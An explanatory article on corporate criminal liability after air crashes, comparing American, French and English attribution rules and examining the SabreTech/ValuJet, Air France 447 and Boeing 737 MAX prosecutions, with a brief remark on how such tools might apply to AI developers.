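# Corporate criminal liability of airlines and manufacturers after crashes

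## Who is prosecuted after an air crash, and for what

Under corporate criminal liability, a court can convict a company of a crime, as well as the people who work for it. After a fatal crash in civil aviation, a prosecutor may charge the airline, the aircraft maker or the firm that maintained the aircraft, but such cases are rare. Most crashes lead to a technical investigation, new safety rules and compensation for the families, without a criminal case. The best-documented prosecutions of companies come from France, where prosecutors charge them with causing the deaths, and the United States, where federal prosecutors have charged them with breaking safety rules or deceiving the regulator.

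### What each body can decide

A prosecutor is one of four bodies that may act after a crash. The safety investigator, such as the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA) in France or the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, usually acts before the prosecutor, to find out what happened and recommend changes. Under the international rules for these investigations, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, their sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and blame and liability are expressly excluded. After the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, the NTSB took part in both foreign investigations and later issued recommendations on certification and on how crews respond to several cockpit alerts at once, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

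An investigator's account of the cause does not settle who is guilty. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the BEA found that the crew had put the aircraft into a stall after mishandling a problem with iced-up sensors. Prosecutors concentrated on poor training and on earlier incidents that Airbus and Air France had not followed up, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. Both accounts can be true, because a pilot's error may be the last in a series of events that began with company decisions years earlier.

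The aviation regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), licenses airlines, certifies aircraft designs and writes the safety rules. The FAA can ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX for twenty months. It can also seek civil fines without proving a crime, even if no one has died. These fines can be small relative to a manufacturer's income. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some of them connected with a mid-air emergency on an Alaska Airlines flight, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

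Civil courts decide who owes compensation, and how much. Even a single death can lead to a large award. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash was awarded $29 million. A company can be held civilly liable without being convicted of a crime, even within one case. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus over flight 447 but held them civilly liable. It had found carelessness but no certain causal link to the crash, as Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) explains. The court could rule on both kinds of liability because French procedure lets a victim or relative join the criminal case as a civil party, to claim damages and be heard.

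The prosecutor decides whether to bring a charge, against whom, and for which offence. Only a criminal court can then find a company guilty, and it also decides the sentence. Prosecutors in different countries may disagree about the same accident. The Spanish airline Swiftair operated an Air Algérie flight that crashed in Mali in 2014, and Spanish prosecutors closed their investigation without charging anyone. A Paris court convicted the airline in September 2026, as MyJoyOnline's *Families welcome guilty verdict over Mali crash that killed 116* reports. French law allows prosecutions over serious offences abroad against French victims, and 54 of the dead were French.

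### Why charge the company

One reason to prosecute a company after an air crash is that the pilots whose mistakes contributed to it are often dead. A better reason is that the fault may lie in a training course that nobody scheduled, or in a series of incident reports that several people saw but nobody acted on. Each employee's share may be too small to count as a crime. The Paris appeals court took this view of flight 447 in May 2026, when it reversed the acquittals of Air France and Airbus, the only defendants. It found that the companies' faults had built up over time and together made the accident possible.

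Prosecuting the company also has practical advantages. A company has the money to pay compensation and, unlike a mechanic, controls the manuals, staffing and schedules that a court or prosecutor may want changed. But nobody can imprison a company, and shareholders who had no part in the decision may bear the cost of a fine.

Prosecutors can charge a company and its employees together. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, a grand jury indicted the repair firm SabreTech and three of its employees. Only the firm was convicted. Two of the employees were acquitted and the third fled before trial, according to Judge Dubina's appeal judgment in *United States of America v. Sabretech, Inc* (2001). In the Boeing case, prosecutors based the charge against the company on the conduct of two employees who they alleged had intentionally misled the FAA.

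### Negligence, recklessness and wilfulness

Criminal offences differ in how much fault the prosecutor must prove. Suppose, for example, a mechanic replaces a fuel line overnight and leaves one coupling loose. The aircraft takes off in the morning, fuel leaks onto a hot engine, and people die.

In one version, a phone call interrupted the mechanic, and he forgot to go back over the coupling before starting the next task. It didn't occur to him that anything was loose, but a careful mechanic would have checked. This is negligence, the failure to take due care.

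Now suppose he remembers the coupling at the end of his shift. He thinks it is probably tight but knows that it may not be, and he knows what a fuel leak can do. He leaves it because opening the engine again would delay the flight. This is recklessness, because he has knowingly run a risk.

In another version of the story, a safety rule requires a second person to inspect every fuel coupling before the aircraft flies. The mechanic knows the rule, but no inspector is on duty, so he signs the form in the inspector's name. This is wilfulness because he knowingly broke the law. He need not have wished anyone harm, and he may have felt sure that the coupling was sound. Lawyers treat wilfulness as the highest of the three levels, but it concerns his attitude to the rule more than to the danger.

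A mechanic's legal position can differ even when the crash is the same, and this difference has decided real cases. The fault required of a company under the French offence of involuntary manslaughter (*homicide involontaire*, which the press often calls corporate manslaughter) is only negligence. Causation is harder to prove, because the prosecutor must show that the fault certainly contributed to the death, even if indirectly.

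SabreTech's staff had packed old oxygen generators, which can become extremely hot, for carriage on the ValuJet aircraft. The jury acquitted the firm of wilfully breaking the rules on hazardous cargo but convicted it of doing so recklessly. The appeals court threw out the reckless counts because the regulations cited in the indictment carried criminal penalties only for wilful breaches, and the prosecutors had attached them to the wrong statute. Judge Dubina wrote that SabreTech's people "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes". The court upheld one conviction, for wilfully failing to train employees.

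Boeing was charged with conspiracy to defraud the United States, an offense that concerns deceiving the government, in this case about MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the deception killed anyone. In October 2022, however, the judge held that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the people who died. That finding, which appears in the timeline on the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* page, gave their families rights under the Crime Victims' Rights Act (CVRA). The statute entitles crime victims to information, a chance to confer with prosecutors and fair treatment.

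In all three versions of the fuel-line story, only one mechanic's acts and knowledge matter. In a company, one employee may know that the coupling is doubtful while another knows the rule, and the two may never talk. Every corporate charge therefore depends on attribution, the legal rule for deciding whose acts and knowledge count as the company's.

### How a case can end without a trial

American prosecutors settle most corporate cases, and the Boeing prosecution went through each of the main kinds of settlement in turn. These settlements differ in whether the company is convicted and how much say a judge has.

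Under a plea agreement, the company pleads guilty and receives a criminal conviction if a judge accepts the deal. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas rejected the agreement that December.

Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a charge, suspend it, and drop it if the company keeps its promises for a fixed term, so the company avoids a conviction. Boeing's DPA of January 2021 ran for three years and required payments and safety improvements, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), an article by the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, who calls it a sweetheart deal. A judge must approve the suspension of the case. However, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, took the view in 2023 that federal trial judges have no authority to review the substance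 of a DPA, and repeated it in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Prosecutors also decide whether the company has broken its promises, and in May 2024 they decided that Boeing had.

A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) is a contract in which prosecutors promise not to prosecute if the company keeps its own promises. If no charge is pending, it does not need a judge's approval. Boeing signed its NPA in May 2025 with the old charge still on file, so prosecutors had to ask Judge O'Connor for leave to dismiss it. He granted the request in November, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He read the case law as not allowing him to refuse merely because he disagreed about the public interest. Prosecutors argued for settling because a jury might acquit Boeing altogether (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The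 CVRA gave the families a right to confer about the deal and the dismissal, but not to veto them.

Any of these agreements may include a corporate monitor, an independent person who checks the company's compliance and reports to the authorities. The company usually proposes candidates and the Justice Department approves one, though a judge has a say if the monitor is part of a sentence. It matters who chooses the monitor because the monitor is meant to be independent. The 2025 agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, as Fortune (2025) noted when the judge dismissed the charge.

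French law has long excluded involuntary manslaughter from its guilty-plea procedure, and its settlement scheme for companies covers other offences, such as corruption and tax fraud. A manslaughter case against a company after a crash therefore ends in a judgment once it reaches a French court.

### The main cases

The table includes one prosecution not mentioned above. Continental Airlines stood trial in France over the crash of an Air France Concorde near Paris in 2000, because a metal strip from a Continental aircraft had been lying on the runway. The second-to-last column shows the number of years from the crash to the latest ruling, calculated by subtracting one calendar year from the other.

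| Crash | Deaths | Company | Charge | Result | Years | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuJet 592, Florida, 1996 | 110 | SabreTech (repair firm) | Hazardous-cargo offences, false records, failure to train | Convicted of wilful failure to train; reckless counts thrown out on appeal in 2001 | 5 | Yes as to guilt; the appeals court ordered a new sentence |
| Concorde, near Paris, 2000 | 113 | Continental (airline) | Involuntary manslaughter | Convicted in 2010, cleared on appeal in 2012 | 12 | Yes |
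| Air France 447, Atlantic, 2009 | 228 | Air France (airline) and Airbus (manufacturer) | Involuntary manslaughter | Acquitted in 2023, convicted on appeal in May 2026; €225,000 fine each | 17 | No; both companies have appealed |
| Air Algérie 5017, Mali, 2014 | 116 | Swiftair (airline) | Involuntary manslaughter | Convicted in September 2026; €225,000 fine | 12 | No; ten days to appeal from 28 September 2026 |
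| Lion Air 610, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | 189 and 157 | Boeing (manufacturer) | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Charge dismissed in 2025 under an NPA; families' challenge failed in 2026 | 8 and 7 | Yes, unless Boeing breaches the NPA |

Air France and Airbus have recently appealed their convictions to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews points of law, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris, Airbus et Air France*. In May 2026 the American appeals court refused to rehear the Boeing families' case, Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Among the five prosecutions, the only conviction beyond further appeal is SabreTech's, on one count of failing to train its staff.

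Such prosecutions may hold a company accountable, through a public finding that it was at fault and consequences that it has to bear. The prospect of a charge may also make other companies more careful before anyone dies. The cases do not obviously achieve both accountability and deterrence. CNA estimated that the French fines came to a few minutes of revenue for Air France or Airbus, but family groups had wanted a conviction as formal recognition of what they had suffered. Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing undertook to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, but it has no conviction.

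The other question is which of these tools, if any, would suit a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. At both AI developers and aircraft makers, large teams build a complicated product, a failure may not be caused by any one person, and the authorities depend on the company for much of what they know about the product. But aviation prosecutors work with detailed safety rules and with professional investigators who can usually establish how a crash happened. The AI industry has much less of both, so an offence that relies on either may be of little use there.

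## How a crime is attributed to a company

The rules of attribution vary widely between countries. In American federal courts, almost any employee's acts and knowledge can count as the company's. French law requires the offence to have been committed by a governing body or representative of the company. English law long counted only the acts and knowledge of the company's most senior people, but Parliament has extended the rule to more people in stages, most recently in June 2026.

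A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A repair firm sends a used gas cylinder by air freight. A safety regulation requires a cap over the valve, but the storeroom has run out of caps, so the mechanic packs the cylinder without one. He tells his shift supervisor, who does nothing. A year earlier, the board had cancelled the firm's course on packing dangerous goods, to save money. The cylinder leaks in flight, and the fire kills everyone on board. Whether the firm is guilty depends on the country, and sometimes on which of these people knew about the regulation.

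### The American rule

Federal courts in the United States apply *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this rule, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it as part of their job and intends, at least partly, to benefit the company. This applies to employees of any rank, even if no superior approved or knew of the crime.

The rule goes back to the US Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for shipping sugar between New York and Detroit, and the law required it to charge everyone the same. Its traffic managers privately agreed to pay back 5 cents so that a Detroit dealer would not switch to shipping by water. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager. He was fined $6,000 in total, and the railroad $108,000.

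On appeal the railroad argued that neither its directors nor its shareholders had authorised a crime, and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The justices disagreed. Civil courts already made companies pay for wrongs that employees committed at work, even against express orders, and the justices thought criminal liability went "only a step farther". They also reasoned that prosecutors could not stop the rebates by punishing only individuals, because the companies were the ones that gained. The justices accepted that companies cannot commit some crimes, but did not list them.

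The statute in the sugar case expressly treated an employee's act as the railroad's own. Federal courts have since applied the principle to statutes without such a clause. Its main limit is the requirement of benefit to the company. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing on the English reforms by the law firm Slaughter and May, calls this requirement an important pillar of the American case for holding companies responsible. Under it, an employer is not guilty of theft when a mechanic steals valve caps to sell for himself.

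Suppose that the mechanic who packed the cylinder knew the regulation but left the cap off so that the shipment would make its flight. The firm is guilty because he wilfully broke a safety rule while doing his job and for the firm's benefit. It could still be guilty even if the board had a standing order never to ship an uncapped cylinder. The firm would also be guilty if the supervisor knew the rule and let the cylinder be shipped. In either case, the board's decision about training is irrelevant to the firm's guilt.

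If the offence requires wilfulness and neither employee has heard of the regulation, nobody has committed a crime and there is nothing to attribute to the company. The company then benefits from having cancelled the training course, which left its staff unaware of the rule they were breaking.

### Adding up what employees know

The knowledge could also be split between two employees. The mechanic knows that the cylinder has no cap, while a clerk in the compliance office knows that the rules require one on such cylinders but never hears about this one, so nobody knows both facts. Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, a court can combine them and treat the firm as knowing that it was shipping a cylinder without a required cap.

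The best-known statement of the doctrine is in *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers but convicted the bank on 31 counts.

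The trial judge had told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew yet another, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this let the jurors convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among departments and should not escape liability because no single employee had combined that knowledge.

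Critics can fairly object that the doctrine attributes to a company a state of mind that nobody in it had. This objection is strongest when the offence requires wilfulness. Facts known in different offices can still belong to the company, as its files do. But a person has to decide to break the law, and combining the intentions of several people who each meant to obey it does not produce an intention to break it. The bank was in effect complaining that the judge had relabelled negligence as wilfulness.

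The judge had partly addressed this point. Jurors could use collective knowledge only to establish what the bank knew. To find that it had acted wilfully, they also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. She told them to consider how far the bank had informed its staff, checked on them and responded to warnings. Under this test, jurors do not have to pretend that a company has a mind, because they are judging how managers ran the bank. The test also brings wilfulness closer to recklessness, since a company may be flagrantly indifferent to a rule that none of its staff set out to break.

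The bank's conviction may not have depended on combining what different employees knew. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable, and once chose not to report because McDonough was "a good customer". One employee's wilful failure to report would be enough under the ordinary rule, even though the jury acquitted that head teller of aiding the offence. An employee's acquittal did not clear Boeing either, which stayed bound by its 2021 settlement after a jury acquitted its former technical pilot.

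The doctrine therefore attributes to the repair firm knowledge that no single employee had. The prosecutor would still need to prove flagrant indifference. The cancelled course is useful evidence of this, especially if somebody had warned the board what the course covered.

### The French rule

Article 121-2 of the French Penal Code, in force since 1994, makes companies liable for offences that their "organs or representatives" commit on their behalf. The French constitutional court's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-865 QPC du 19 novembre 2020* describes this as liability "par ricochet" (by rebound), because the offence must be attributed to a person, or a body made up of people, before it can be attributed to the company.

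An official answer on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, explains whose offences can make a company criminally liable. The organs of a company include its shareholders' meeting, its board and its chief executive. A company is not liable for an offence by an ordinary employee who has no authority to represent it, even if he commits the offence for its benefit. It may be liable for offences by people who run it without a formal position, since otherwise the real managers could hide behind figureheads.

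Who counts as a "representative" is less settled. A chief executive may delegate powers to a manager, for example over safety at one site, and that manager's offence can then make the company criminally liable. According to the lawyers Boeringer and Millerand, some scholars read the decisions of the Cour de cassation as also including people without delegated powers, but others disagree.

French courts have also changed how precisely a prosecutor must identify the person at fault. In January 2000 the Cour de cassation quashed a ruling that blamed SNCF, the national railway, for negligence committed either by itself or by employees who controlled the relevant decisions. It required proof that an organ or representative of the company had committed the offence. According to Soulier Avocats' *La nécessaire identification de l'organe ou du représentant*, the court later allowed judges to presume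 this, but explicit identification then became the rule again. A commentary on Dalloz Étudiant, a legal education site, criticises the case law for obscuring a text that was plainly meant to cover directors and managers.

Article 121-2 would almost reverse the American result in the cylinder case. The mechanic's omission would not be attributed to the firm, nor would the supervisor's, unless he held delegated powers over safety. The board's decision to cancel the course would be, because the board is an organ of the firm and made the decision to save it money. Involuntary manslaughter requires only negligence, so the prosecutor need not show that the directors knew about valve caps. The prosecutor must also prove that cancelling the course certainly contributed to the deaths, which would be harder.

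The case would be weaker if the board had made no decision and a training manager with no delegated powers had forgotten to renew the course. The prosecutor would then have to blame the board or the chief executive for failing to notice, and that failure may not be negligent in a firm with hundreds of courses. If the board had kept the course and the mechanic had ignored it, there would be no case against the firm.

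### England and the directing mind

For most crimes, an English prosecutor used to have to show that someone who was the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. According to Slaughter and May, this usually meant a board member. The test is easy to meet if the repair firm is a workshop whose owner packs the cylinder himself. But suppose the firm has five hangars and a board that meets in another city. No director knew about the cylinder, and the board's vote on training may be too remote from it to make any director personally guilty of manslaughter. The prosecution would then fail, even if the larger firm was run worse than the workshop.

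Parliament changed the rule for deaths before it changed the general rule. Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, a company commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the dead person. A breach is gross if the conduct falls "far below" what could reasonably be expected in the circumstances. Senior management's conduct must also be "a substantial element" in the breach. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in actually running them.

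Prosecutors therefore no longer need one guilty director. *Extract from an article on corporate manslaughter act 2007* quotes the lawyer Guy Bastable, who points out that they may add together the failings of several senior managers. This is easier to justify than adding together what different people knew. Poor decisions by several managers can produce a badly organised firm, and showing this doesn't require treating the firm as if it had a mind.

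The Act suits the cylinder case quite well. A jury could consider the cancelled course together with the empty storeroom and the lack of any system for acting on what the mechanic reported. It could convict if it found the whole arrangement fell far below a reasonable standard and caused the deaths, and that senior managers were responsible for a substantial part of it. Ordinary carelessness by the board would not be enough, though it might be in France. The firm would also not be liable under the Act if a local foreman cancelled the training on his own initiative, or if head office ran a good system and one supervisor ignored it.

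### The senior-manager rule now covers all offences

The general test changed on 26 December 2023. From then, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*, a company could be guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it. This rule did not cover safety failures such as a missing valve cap. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repealed it and, from 29 June 2026, replaced it with one that covers every offence in the United Kingdom. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within "the actual or apparent scope of their authority", the company commits it too. The new rule does not apply if all the conduct took place abroad and would not have been an offence by the company itself.

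The definition of a senior manager is close to the one in the 2007 Act. Slaughter and May think it could include regional managers, senior project managers and heads of division. The company need not have authorised the crime. Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers changes* quotes official guidance that the act need only be of a type the manager had authority to do. The old directing-mind test survives as an alternative, according to a briefing on Mondaq, a legal news site.

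The shift supervisor in the cylinder case is probably too junior for section 250 to apply. If he passed the problem to the firm's head of maintenance, and she knowingly broke the safety regulation by approving the shipment, the firm would also be guilty of that offence. But section 250 still requires her to have committed the whole offence herself, so the prosecutor cannot combine her knowledge with the clerk's, or her carelessness with the finance director's.

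Two law firms' readings of section 250 also conflict with the existing statute on manslaughter. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) argues that prosecutors can now charge a company with gross negligence manslaughter through a grossly negligent senior manager, and so avoid the harder questions about how the firm was organised that arise under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. Travers Smith also sees an alternative route there. However, section 20 of the 2007 Act, which Kingsley Napley do not discuss, abolished that offence "in its application to corporations". According to the Act's official notes, corporate manslaughter cases would in future come under the Act itself.

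Section 250 arguably revives the offence for companies, because it is the later law and covers any offence that a senior manager commits. But it does not mention section 20, and Parliament may not have meant to revive the offence by implication. Until a court decides, the 2007 Act is the safer basis for a prosecutor who wants a conviction for the deaths themselves.

### Rogue staff and large firms

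The railroad's 1909 complaint that fining a company punishes people who did nothing wrong still has supporters. In *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz* (2010), Hasnas argues that making a company guilty of its employees' crimes is inconsistent with the ethical values behind Anglo-American criminal law, and that corporate criminal liability should be abandoned. His objection is strongest when an employee hides a crime from a firm that had taken every reasonable step to prevent it. Under respondeat superior, the firm may still be guilty, even though the shareholders who pay the fine were no more able than the police to stop the employee.

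English law now goes further than American law in one respect, because section 250 does not require any benefit to the company. Slaughter and May give the example of a senior manager who diverts the company's money into his own account. In theory, the company could be guilty of the fraud committed against it. Good compliance procedures are no defence. Prosecutors would probably not prosecute such a company, but it would depend on their discretion. They cannot offer a DPA as a compromise for most of the offences that section 250 has added.

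The objection to a narrow rule is that it lets large companies off. The more layers of management there are between the directors and the hangar, the less any director is likely to know, and under the directing-mind test the directors' ignorance protected the company. Directors might even have had a reason not to ask. In smaller firms, the people in charge are closer to the work. The recent corporate manslaughter convictions that Kingsley Napley list include a nursery, a guttering firm, two waste companies and a pig feed supplier called Greenfeeds, where two workers drowned in a tanker. The judge found that Greenfeeds had "simply ignored" repeated warnings. A senior manager and her husband, a director, also received prison sentences.

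This list supports only limited conclusions because it omits companies that prosecutors investigated but never charged. Roper (2022) argues that there have been few cases under the 2007 Act mainly because the enforcement system is complicated, rather than because prosecutors must prove senior management's involvement. Slaughter and May report that by May 2026, almost two and a half years after the 2023 rule took effect, prosecutors had brought no cases under it. This supports Roper's argument, since a wider attribution rule has little effect if investigators lack the means or the will to use it.

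As a compromise, Parliament has since 2010 created offences of failing to prevent bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion, and fraud. A company is liable if its staff or others acting for it commit these crimes, however junior they are, unless it can show that it had proper procedures to stop them. A careful firm therefore has a defence if a rogue employee commits the crime, but a large firm can be convicted even if its directors knew nothing. The defence also gives companies a reason to keep training their staff, which respondeat superior alone does not.

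The objection that companies should not answer for rogue employees is weaker in air safety than in fraud. A mechanic who leaves off a safety cap to meet a deadline is not stealing from his employer, and the employer set the deadline and decided what parts to stock. The case for a broad rule is therefore stronger in industries where shortcuts save the company money. But all of these rules start from something a person did, so even a broad one cannot help a prosecutor who charges an offence that no employee committed.

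## The SabreTech prosecution and the problem of choosing an offence

SabreTech's prosecutors lost eight of their nine convictions on appeal, even though they could rely on respondeat superior, the broadest of the attribution rules. The appeals court overturned the eight because the offence charged did not apply to the regulations that the firm had allegedly broken, not because of any problem with attribution.

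### From the cabin ceiling to the cargo hold

In early 1996 ValuJet sent three used MD-80 airliners to SabreTech's hangar in Miami for overhaul. Above the seats were chemical oxygen generators, steel cylinders that supply the passengers' masks if the cabin loses pressure. A light pull on a cord, or lanyard, removes a pin, and a spring-loaded hammer strikes a small explosive charge. The resulting chemical reaction releases oxygen and heats the outside of the cylinder to about 450 to 500°F (230 to 260°C). Most of the generators on two of the aircraft had passed their 12-year service life, so ValuJet asked SabreTech to replace them all. The NTSB's accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), traces what happened to the old ones.

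Mechanics removed about 144 generators, roughly 138 of which had never been set off. ValuJet's instructions included fitting a cap over the firing pin of every unused generator so that the hammer could not set it off. SabreTech had no caps. Its Miami hangar had not done this job before, and the contract required ValuJet to supply unusual parts unless the two companies agreed otherwise. The mechanics considered taking the caps from the new generators but had to leave those caps on until they had tested the masks.

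According to Judge Dubina's appeal opinion, a mechanic named John Taber asked his supervisor about the caps. The supervisor told him to put the old generators aside and keep working. Taber and two colleagues wound the lanyards around the firing pins and taped down the ends. Other mechanics cut the lanyards off.

SabreTech was behind schedule and had agreed to credit ValuJet $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late. Mechanics were working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week. One of them signed the work card for the first aircraft without checking whether anyone had fitted the caps. The mechanic who signed for the second said his lead mechanic had told him to "go out there and sell this job". An inspector knew the caps were missing but signed a related card after a lead mechanic assured him that the parts department would deal with it.

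Most of the generators ended up in five cardboard boxes on the floor of the shipping area. SabreTech had no written procedure for telling the shipping staff what was in a box or whether it was dangerous. A few days before the crash, the director of logistics ordered the floor cleared because a potential customer was coming to inspect the premises. A stock clerk suggested sending the boxes to ValuJet in Atlanta, and the director agreed.

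The clerk put bubble wrap on top of the generators and labelled the boxes as aircraft parts. He asked a colleague to list the generators on the shipping ticket as empty oxygen canisters, and the colleague wrote "Oxy Canisters Empty". The clerk later told investigators that he did not know what the cylinders were. He had assumed from their green tags that they were empty, but had not read the reason for removal that the mechanics had written there, which was that the generators were out of date.

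On 11 May ValuJet's ramp staff loaded the boxes into the forward hold of flight 592, on top of a large spare tyre. One of them heard a "clink" as he put a box down. Their lead agent showed the ticket to the first officer, but they did not discuss what it said about the canisters. About six and a half minutes after controllers cleared the flight for take-off, the cockpit recorder picked up an unexplained sound. Twenty-two seconds later people were shouting "fire". The aircraft crashed in the Everglades less than four minutes after the sound, killing all 110 people on board. *Jet Repair Company Sentenced for Role in Plane Crash* (Sutcliffe, 2000) reports trial testimony that the jolting of take-off set off the generators, and that the fire then disabled the aircraft's control cables.

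### ValuJet's part, and the regulator's

The NTSB named three probable causes. SabreTech had failed to prepare, pack and identify the generators properly, ValuJet had failed to oversee its maintenance contractors, and the FAA had failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in this type of cargo hold.

ValuJet had audited SabreTech in February 1996. It listed problems including unlabelled spray bottles and a certificate that was not on public display, but it did not list the lack of training in hazardous materials. SabreTech had still not replied in writing when the aircraft crashed. One of ValuJet's representatives at the hangar said he had seen the generators without caps, warned mechanics of the danger and repeatedly asked for a box of the generators to be moved. The SabreTech staff he named denied this.

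ValuJet's policy on dangerous cargo was also inconsistent. Its operations manual stated that the airline did not carry hazardous materials, and the FAA had approved its programme on that basis. But in April 1996 ValuJet had added instructions to its maintenance manual for shipping hazardous aircraft parts, although they did not mention oxygen generators. A former senior vice-president told investigators that he had been "led to believe" that the airline was authorised to carry such parts.

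The hold was sealed so that a fire would use up the available oxygen and go out, which could not work with a cargo that produced its own oxygen. The NTSB had asked the FAA to review such holds in 1981, after a fire killed 301 people on a Saudi airliner, and in 1984 it had called for fire detectors in all of them. The FAA introduced tougher linings instead. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for responding weakly to earlier fires involving oxygen generators and for supervising both companies poorly. The FAA's chief maintenance inspector for ValuJet had spent about two hours at the February audit.

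Prosecutors charged only SabreTech and its employees. SabreTech played the most direct part in putting the generators on the aircraft, but the case the jury heard concerned the last stage of a failure for which the NTSB also held two other organisations partly responsible.

### The 24 counts

A federal grand jury indicted SabreTech and three employees in July 1999. Lopez, in FlightGlobal, described the employees as a former vice-president and two mechanics. The published appeal opinion misprints the indictment date as 13 July 1991, five years before the crash. The case has a 1999 docket number, and the Los Angeles Times' *Contractor Charged in Death of 110 on Valujet* (1999) covered the charges that week.

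SabreTech faced 23 of the 24 counts. The other, count II, accused only an employee, Daniel Gonzalez, of making a false statement, and the jury acquitted him.

| Counts | Charge against SabreTech | Verdict | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Conspiracy to make false statements in maintenance records | Not guilty | – |
| III to VI | Knowingly and wilfully making false statements in those records | Not guilty | – |
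| Odd numbers, VII to XXI (eight counts) | Wilfully causing hazardous material to travel by air without the required packing, marking and labelling | Not guilty | – |
| Even numbers, VIII to XXII (eight counts) | Wilfully or recklessly causing oxygen generators to travel by air | Guilty of recklessness | Void |
| XXIII | Wilfully failing to train employees | Guilty | Upheld |
| XXIV | Wilfully placing destructive devices on the aircraft | Not guilty | – |

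The false-statement charges concerned the maintenance paperwork. Sutcliffe reports that SabreTech had signed for caps that were not there. But signing a false statement is a crime under this statute only if the signer knows it is false. The mechanic who signed for the first aircraft told investigators that he had been thinking about whether that aircraft was fit to fly with its new generators. This is a poor excuse for not reading what he was signing, but it may well have left jurors unsure whether he knew the statement was false.

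The most ambitious count, on destructive devices, came from the Aircraft Sabotage Act and required prosecutors to show that SabreTech had put the devices on the aircraft wilfully. The generators contained a small explosive charge, but the clerk had apparently believed that they were empty, and other staff had taped the lanyards to stop the generators going off, which is hard to reconcile with sabotage.

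On the sixteen carriage counts, the jury could choose between two levels of fault for the same shipment. It rejected wilfulness and found recklessness. These verdicts are consistent because someone can knowingly run a risk without knowing that a regulation prohibits it. SabreTech's lack of training may even have helped its defence here, as with the cancelled course in the cylinder example.

The court convicted none of the employees. The judge dismissed the carriage charge against the mechanic Eugene Florence for lack of evidence, and the jury cleared him of the rest. This did not protect SabreTech, because the conduct of uncharged supervisors, inspectors and clerks could also count as the company's.

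### Why the reckless counts were void

The prosecutors brought the reckless counts under section 46312 of Title 49 of the US Code. At the time, this section made it a crime to recklessly cause hazardous material to travel by air, but only if doing so breached a regulation made "under this part", meaning the part of the Code on air commerce and safety. The offence therefore depended on the breach of a separate safety rule, called a predicate regulation.

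The regulations in the indictment were the government's general rules on packing, marking and labelling hazardous materials for transport. The agency that issued them had cited only the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act as its authority. That Act had its own criminal penalty, in section 5124, which applied only to wilful breaches. The prosecutors had therefore taken the level of fault from one statute and the regulations from another. In October 2001 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, held that they could not combine the two.

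The mismatch had gone unnoticed for more than twenty years. Until 1974, aviation law had contained both the rules on dangerous air cargo and the penalty for breaking them. Congress then passed the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act, which covered all forms of transport, and at the same time amended the old aviation offence to cover recklessness. A new agency reissued the regulations with references to the new Act instead of aviation law, so by January 1977 the recklessness offence no longer applied to breaches of those regulations. Dubina found only one earlier reported case in which prosecutors had charged anyone with recklessly sending hazardous material by air, and that defendant had not raised the point.

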